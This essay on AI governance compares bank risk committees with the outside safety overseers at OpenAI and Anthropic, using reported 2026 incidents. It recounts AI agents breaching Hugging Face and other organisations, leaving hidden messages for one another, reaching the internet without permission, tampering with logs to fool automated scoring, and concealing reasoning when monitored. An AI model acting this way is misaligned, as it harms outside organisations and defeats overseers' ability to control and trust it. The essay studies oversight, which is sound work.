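OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments are not yet much like a financial audit, in which an auditor checks a company's accounts as a whole against standards the company did not write. Each of the four assessors examines one part of OpenAI's work within an agreed scope. As thezvi notes, none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which would probably be the closest equivalent to an ordinary audit.

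The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the bank model. Firms that sign it agree to make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing their most serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. A committee like a bank's could meet the first commitment, but OpenAI's committee may lack the resources described in the second.

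### What the attorneys general can enforce

California has some continuing oversight of OpenAI's arrangement. Senior people at the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

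The committee itself has less protection. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

California sued OpenAI on the same day the company announced its assessors. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case does not directly test the committee's powers. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky.

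The complaint also shows that an outside enforcer can depend on the company for information. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem. But if a state that can demand documents has to sue while still asking for basic facts, it is unlikely to notice quickly when managers withhold something from the committee.

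The state is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's parent. The complaint also quotes a warning about losing control of AI that appears word for word in Christiano's statement on joining the committee.

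## What the bank evidence predicts for AI safety overseers

The research on banks supports six predictions about the outside safety overseers of AI firms, some of them much better than others.

| Prediction | Finding at banks | Strength of the finding | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a firm to have an overseer will not by itself lower risk | Banks that had to add a risk committee became no safer than similar banks | Moderate: two teams agree, but their samples are small | Serious incidents fall more at firms that had to add an overseer than at other firms |
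| Overseers without their own staff and raw data will learn of serious problems late, often from outsiders | Wells Fargo's committee heard of 230 dismissals when investigators had counted more than 2,500 departures | Moderate: good documents, but only from banks where something went wrong | Dated records show that overseers heard before the public did, and in time to act |
| Managers will loosen thresholds they control when competitors press them | JPMorgan changed the risk model for a trading unit that exceeded its limits, and Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk assumptions as interest rates rose | Weak: two cases, and no evidence that competitors were the reason in either | A firm keeps its threshold while a less careful competitor gets ahead |
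| Overseers who have doubts but no power over executives will get slow action | Wells Fargo's head of branches stayed seven months after two directors said she should go | Weak: a few cases | Firms act on overseers' objections within days, even when that is costly |
| Compliance work will crowd the agenda | Bank committee chairs estimated that it took 53.7% of meeting time | Weak: estimates from 14 chairs | Minutes show overseers spending most of their time on risks they chose to examine |
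| Expert overseers will help most at firms that wanted oversight | Expertise went with fewer bad loans only on committees that banks set up voluntarily | Weak: one study, and careful banks may also choose experts | Experts change decisions just as often at firms that accepted oversight under pressure |

Several AI firms had serious safety failures in 2026. These provide a first check on the predictions, but an imperfect one, because anyone who makes the predictions now already knows about the failures. Reports from OpenAI's embedded assessors, who began work in November, will be a fairer test.

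### When OpenAI's committee learned about its agents

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, produced the most detailed record of how a warning is passed along inside an AI firm. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that gives the dates when its staff noticed signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What was known | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team |
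| June 27 | Suspicious activity on the research network came from a security test | Staff on call, who advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | Incident responders |
| July 20 | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack that Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 | Incident responders |

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role and announced that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review. The committee must have known by then, eight weeks after the internal team saw the first signs, and may have known earlier. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches.

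If the committee first heard in July, it heard late, as the bank evidence predicts, but for a different reason than at Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's managers knew the number and removed it from the committee's papers. At OpenAI, according to the company's report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July or understand why it mattered. The warning had stopped several levels below the board, so Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings would not have helped.

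This is OpenAI's own account, and missing signals is less embarrassing than deciding to take the risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the same report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert fits the second description, because staff connected the suspicious activity to the test and the message board but still advised that the test could continue.

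The agents then overloaded the server, which went down on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents were on the internet again. In its account of the restart, OpenAI does not identify who approved it. If a committee with the authority to approve restarts had known that the agents were communicating, it could have asked whether they had stopped.

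OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review only July 7 to July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Those dates cover the attack but exclude the observation in May, the advice in June and most of the repair. The two groups received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent. They had unusually good evidence of what the agents did, but their assignment excluded the earlier human decisions that had let the tests continue.

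Blumenthal also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently from OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June and cut off access to it. If they are right, staff knew about a second channel before the attack, and the public learned of it from outsiders. Blumenthal is promoting a bill to require independent audits, so he has a reason to stress the weaknesses of voluntary ones. In his letter, he also asks OpenAI to confirm much of this, so the letter is not proof.

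The software that checks OpenAI's agents' reasoning and actions for dangerous behaviour did not run on these tests. OpenAI has since extended it, and estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI wants staff to receive a warning within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

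This will probably do more good than a committee of part-time directors against an attack that took place over a weekend. But the alerts go to employees, and OpenAI's plan for serious incidents specifies which teams must respond and who may pause work, but not when the committee must be told. The company could send the committee a list of the serious alerts that staff had dismissed, which would have included the June 27 decision.

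### Anthropic found its breaches in old records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests because it had found suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had discovered that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest breach dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months and searched for it only after OpenAI's disclosure.

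The company therefore learned late and because of an outsider. This is weaker evidence about its overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Hamit's report does not mention the Trust, so we cannot tell from it whether the trustees heard from managers, from the directors they elect or from the newspapers.

Anthropic's search also shows why an overseer needs more than access to raw data. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the three breaches involved six of them. An overseer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would have had to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance. At ten minutes each, that is about 2,600 hours, more than most people work in a year.

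Anthropic did it in days because it knew what to look for and did not have to rely on random reading. An overseer would need people who could do the same, and they might also have the harder task of suspecting a problem before anyone else had announced one.

Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and Meta has neither. All three had similar failures, as one would expect if having an overseer does not by itself make a firm safer.

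This comparison is very rough, though, because the firms may run different numbers of dangerous tests and may not search equally hard for breaches. A company that never reviews its old records will find no past breaches to report. Good oversight could even increase the number of known incidents for a while, much as a bank's writedowns can rise when its directors insist on admitting losses.

### Thresholds that a company writes for itself

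OpenAI uses its own Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model is safe to release. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability, the highest of which is Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

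OpenAI had intended to work out the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not yet added them to the framework, which it had last updated in April 2025. OpenAI launched Astra on September 3 with safeguards it had developed over the summer.

This only partly supports the prediction that managers will loosen their thresholds. OpenAI left the threshold unchanged and applied the Critical label to its most important product, although the label invited more scrutiny. It also paused some training and testing while it assessed the danger. But it didn't decide what crossing the threshold would require until it had a valuable model waiting for release. In the office loan example, the equivalent would be a bank that reported every breach of its limit on time but decided, loan by loan, what a breach required it to do.

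California's SB 53 may encourage AI companies to make vaguer promises, because a company can face penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first document.

The older framework provides for stopping development when a model becomes Critical, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The newer document omits the first commitment and mostly applies to models that OpenAI offers to others. It says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one commits the company to working with outside testers. The older framework is still in effect, so OpenAI has not withdrawn these promises. But a company that can be fined for breaking its word has a reason to promise less.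 A model that OpenAI used only internally carried out much of the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model either.

Anthropic is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety threshold. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. To judge the trustees' oversight, we would need to know whether they objected and whether they could have blocked the change. They could elect different directors, but that is a slow way to contest one policy.

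OpenAI has made two decisions that count against the prediction, because a firm that cared only about staying ahead would have made neither. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

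Both decisions came after the Hugging Face attack had drawn a lot of outside attention to the company. Wells Fargo, too, had responded most strongly to outside pressure. Neither report establishes whether OpenAI's committee or its executives made the decision. If the committee did, it has restrained the company when a lot was at stake, which Kolter's testimony about two earlier delays could not show. If the executives did, they were willing to restrain themselves, at least under outside scrutiny.

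OpenAI complained in a November essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other firms follow comparable standards. It proposed thresholds that every firm would share, so that careful firms would not fall behind. Shared thresholds would deal with the competitive pressure if no firm could change one alone. However, OpenAI also wants the limits on AI's capabilities to change as confidence in safety techniques grows, and whoever decides that confidence has grown enough will come under the same pressure.

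### From doubt to action

Kolter and Christiano are the only directors among the nonprofit's 11 who do not also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The OpenAI Foundation has made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The committee can halt a release without the other directors. Removing an executive who ignored its warnings would be harder. If the company's directors refused to act, the nonprofit would have to replace them. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for a majority on the nonprofit's board, all from people who also sit on the company's board. Wells Fargo's board took months to remove Tolstedt, even though it could do so directly.

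There is little evidence yet about how fast OpenAI acts on the committee's doubts. Kolter recalled no resistance to the two delays he formally requested, which counts against the prediction. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for any recommendation it rejected or failed to carry out. A list showing when the committee made each recommendation and when OpenAI responded would be much better evidence than Kolter's recollection or what Blumenthal requested.

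Events in the summer also show that a fast response depends on recognizing a serious problem as well as having the formal power to act. Anthropic's staff halted their tests within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, when they had a reason to worry and control of the tests. OpenAI's on-call staff could have recommended stopping in June, but they did not think the activity was serious enough. An overseer with the power to stop a test would not have helped if they had made the same judgment.

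### Crowded agendas and reluctant firms

Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". His examples, as Fortune (2025) reported them, ranged from AI that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Since then the committee has taken on the Hugging Face review, and it will receive Transluce's findings.

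It is too early to say whether compliance work is crowding out the committee's other work. AI firms have far fewer detailed rules to follow than banks do, so the committee may have more freedom to choose its subjects than the bank chairs had. That could change, because OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its mission and faces a lawsuit from California, and a law requiring audits would add more compliance work. Some of this work would be useful, as stress tests were for bank committees. Minutes that separated the questions members raised from the items a law or regulator required would help show whether compliance is displacing other work.

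The prediction about expertise is hard to check at OpenAI because its committee was first voluntary and then required. The company chose to set it up in 2024, and a year later the attorneys general made the committee's powers a condition of the reorganisation. Christiano's appointment is similarly ambiguous. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that it came about six weeks before a deadline, during an uproar over safety, and suggests it was a public relations move.

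A company may appoint a serious critic for appearances, and he may still challenge its decisions. Christiano asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his expertise will have mattered if the committee requests tests or records that it had not requested before and OpenAI changes some of its plans as a result.

### Where banks are a poor guide

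The finding that independent boards did not protect taxpayers in 2008 may apply less to OpenAI's committee, because the committee owes its duty to a public mission instead of shareholders. But that duty strengthens only the first of the five links between a director and a decision.

AI firms have no deposit insurance, which has mixed effects. An AI firm's investors can lose their own money, so they have more reason than insured depositors to worry about its mistakes. But they need not worry about harm to strangers unless the firm has to pay for it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face was in the same position as the insurer in the earlier example, bearing losses from a risk it had not taken and would not have profited from. Unlike Hugging Face, though, a deposit insurer can inspect banks and charge them for the risk in advance.

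AI firms also have no government examiners like those who supervise banks. Managers therefore have less reason to report a problem before someone else finds it, and overseers are more likely to learn of problems late. The lack of examiners may make only a modest difference, since examiners at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank missed or tolerated serious problems. The embedded assessors may partly make up for it, but OpenAI decides what they can see.

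Measures of AI safety are less settled than measures of bank risk. Anyone with the invented bank's records could check whether it had exceeded its limit on office loans. But a model counts as Critical if it can attack "many well-protected systems", and experts could honestly disagree about how many are enough. Managers can therefore reinterpret a safety threshold more easily than a loan limit. Expertise is also more valuable on an AI firm's committee than on a bank's, because a committee without it would have to accept the company's interpretation of its own tests.

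OpenAI has suggested basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is a definite number, but firms would have to measure it on the same text to compare their figures. It indicates how capable a model is, not how safely a company handles it, so a perplexity threshold would work more like the asset threshold in Dodd-Frank than like a limit on a bank's losses.

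Part-time oversight is harder when incidents unfold quickly. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials early on July 11 and were copying its private code by July 13. Most bad loans take months or years to cause a loss, although banks can also fail quickly. A committee that meets a few times a year cannot manage an incident this fast, but it can check beforehand that monitoring is running on every dangerous test and that someone has the authority to stop a test.

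Researchers will also struggle to measure whether outside oversight works, because there are so few AI firms. Suppose six firms each have a 40% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and better oversight cuts this to 20% at three of them. Counting at most one incident per firm, those three would have fewer incidents than the other three in only about 54% of years. The bank studies had trouble detecting an effect even with 14 banks in the affected group. Evidence about AI overseers will therefore have to come mainly from dated records of particular decisions.

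The best reason to expect AI overseers to do better than bank directors is that AI firms have fuller records. Banks have no transcript of what each loan officer was thinking, but after the attack OpenAI could review millions of its models' training and test runs, including the text of their reasoning. An overseer with access to these records could check a manager's summary against the original, which Wells Fargo's risk committee never did.

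However, the records may become less reliable. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions so that the automated scoring system would accept their answers. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew someone was monitoring it. A loan officer may leave an awkward fact out of a report but does not usually write the bank's only record of what happened. Overseers will need logs that the models cannot alter and a way to check that a model's written reasoning matches what it does.

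### What AI firms could borrow from auditors

In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies copy an arrangement common at banks, dividing responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who build and run AI systems manage the risks of their own work. Separate risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board.

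At OpenAI in June 2026, the people running the security test would have been in the first group and the staff on call in the second. Internal auditors would later have examined a sample of alerts, including those that staff had dismissed, to check whether the decisions were sound. They could have found the June 27 decision without knowing about the message board. They probably would not have reached it before the attack two weeks later, since auditors usually review work after the event.

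Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, find weak safety practices and receive reports from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, the committee could then have staff to rely on, and employees could have a safer way to report problems. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be enough, but thinks companies should start with practices that already exist.

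Dividing responsibility among several groups can encourage each to rely on the others. At Wells Fargo, internal auditors missed the sales problem and left a colleague's warning for someone else to deal with.

Auditors also work best when they have a standard to check against. An AI firm's internal auditors could confirm that staff had followed the company's safety framework, but they would find it harder to judge whether the framework was good enough. Checking compliance would still be an improvement at OpenAI, where no embedded assessor has that job. As with a bank's CRO, much would depend on whether the chief executive could dismiss the head of audit without the committee's approval.
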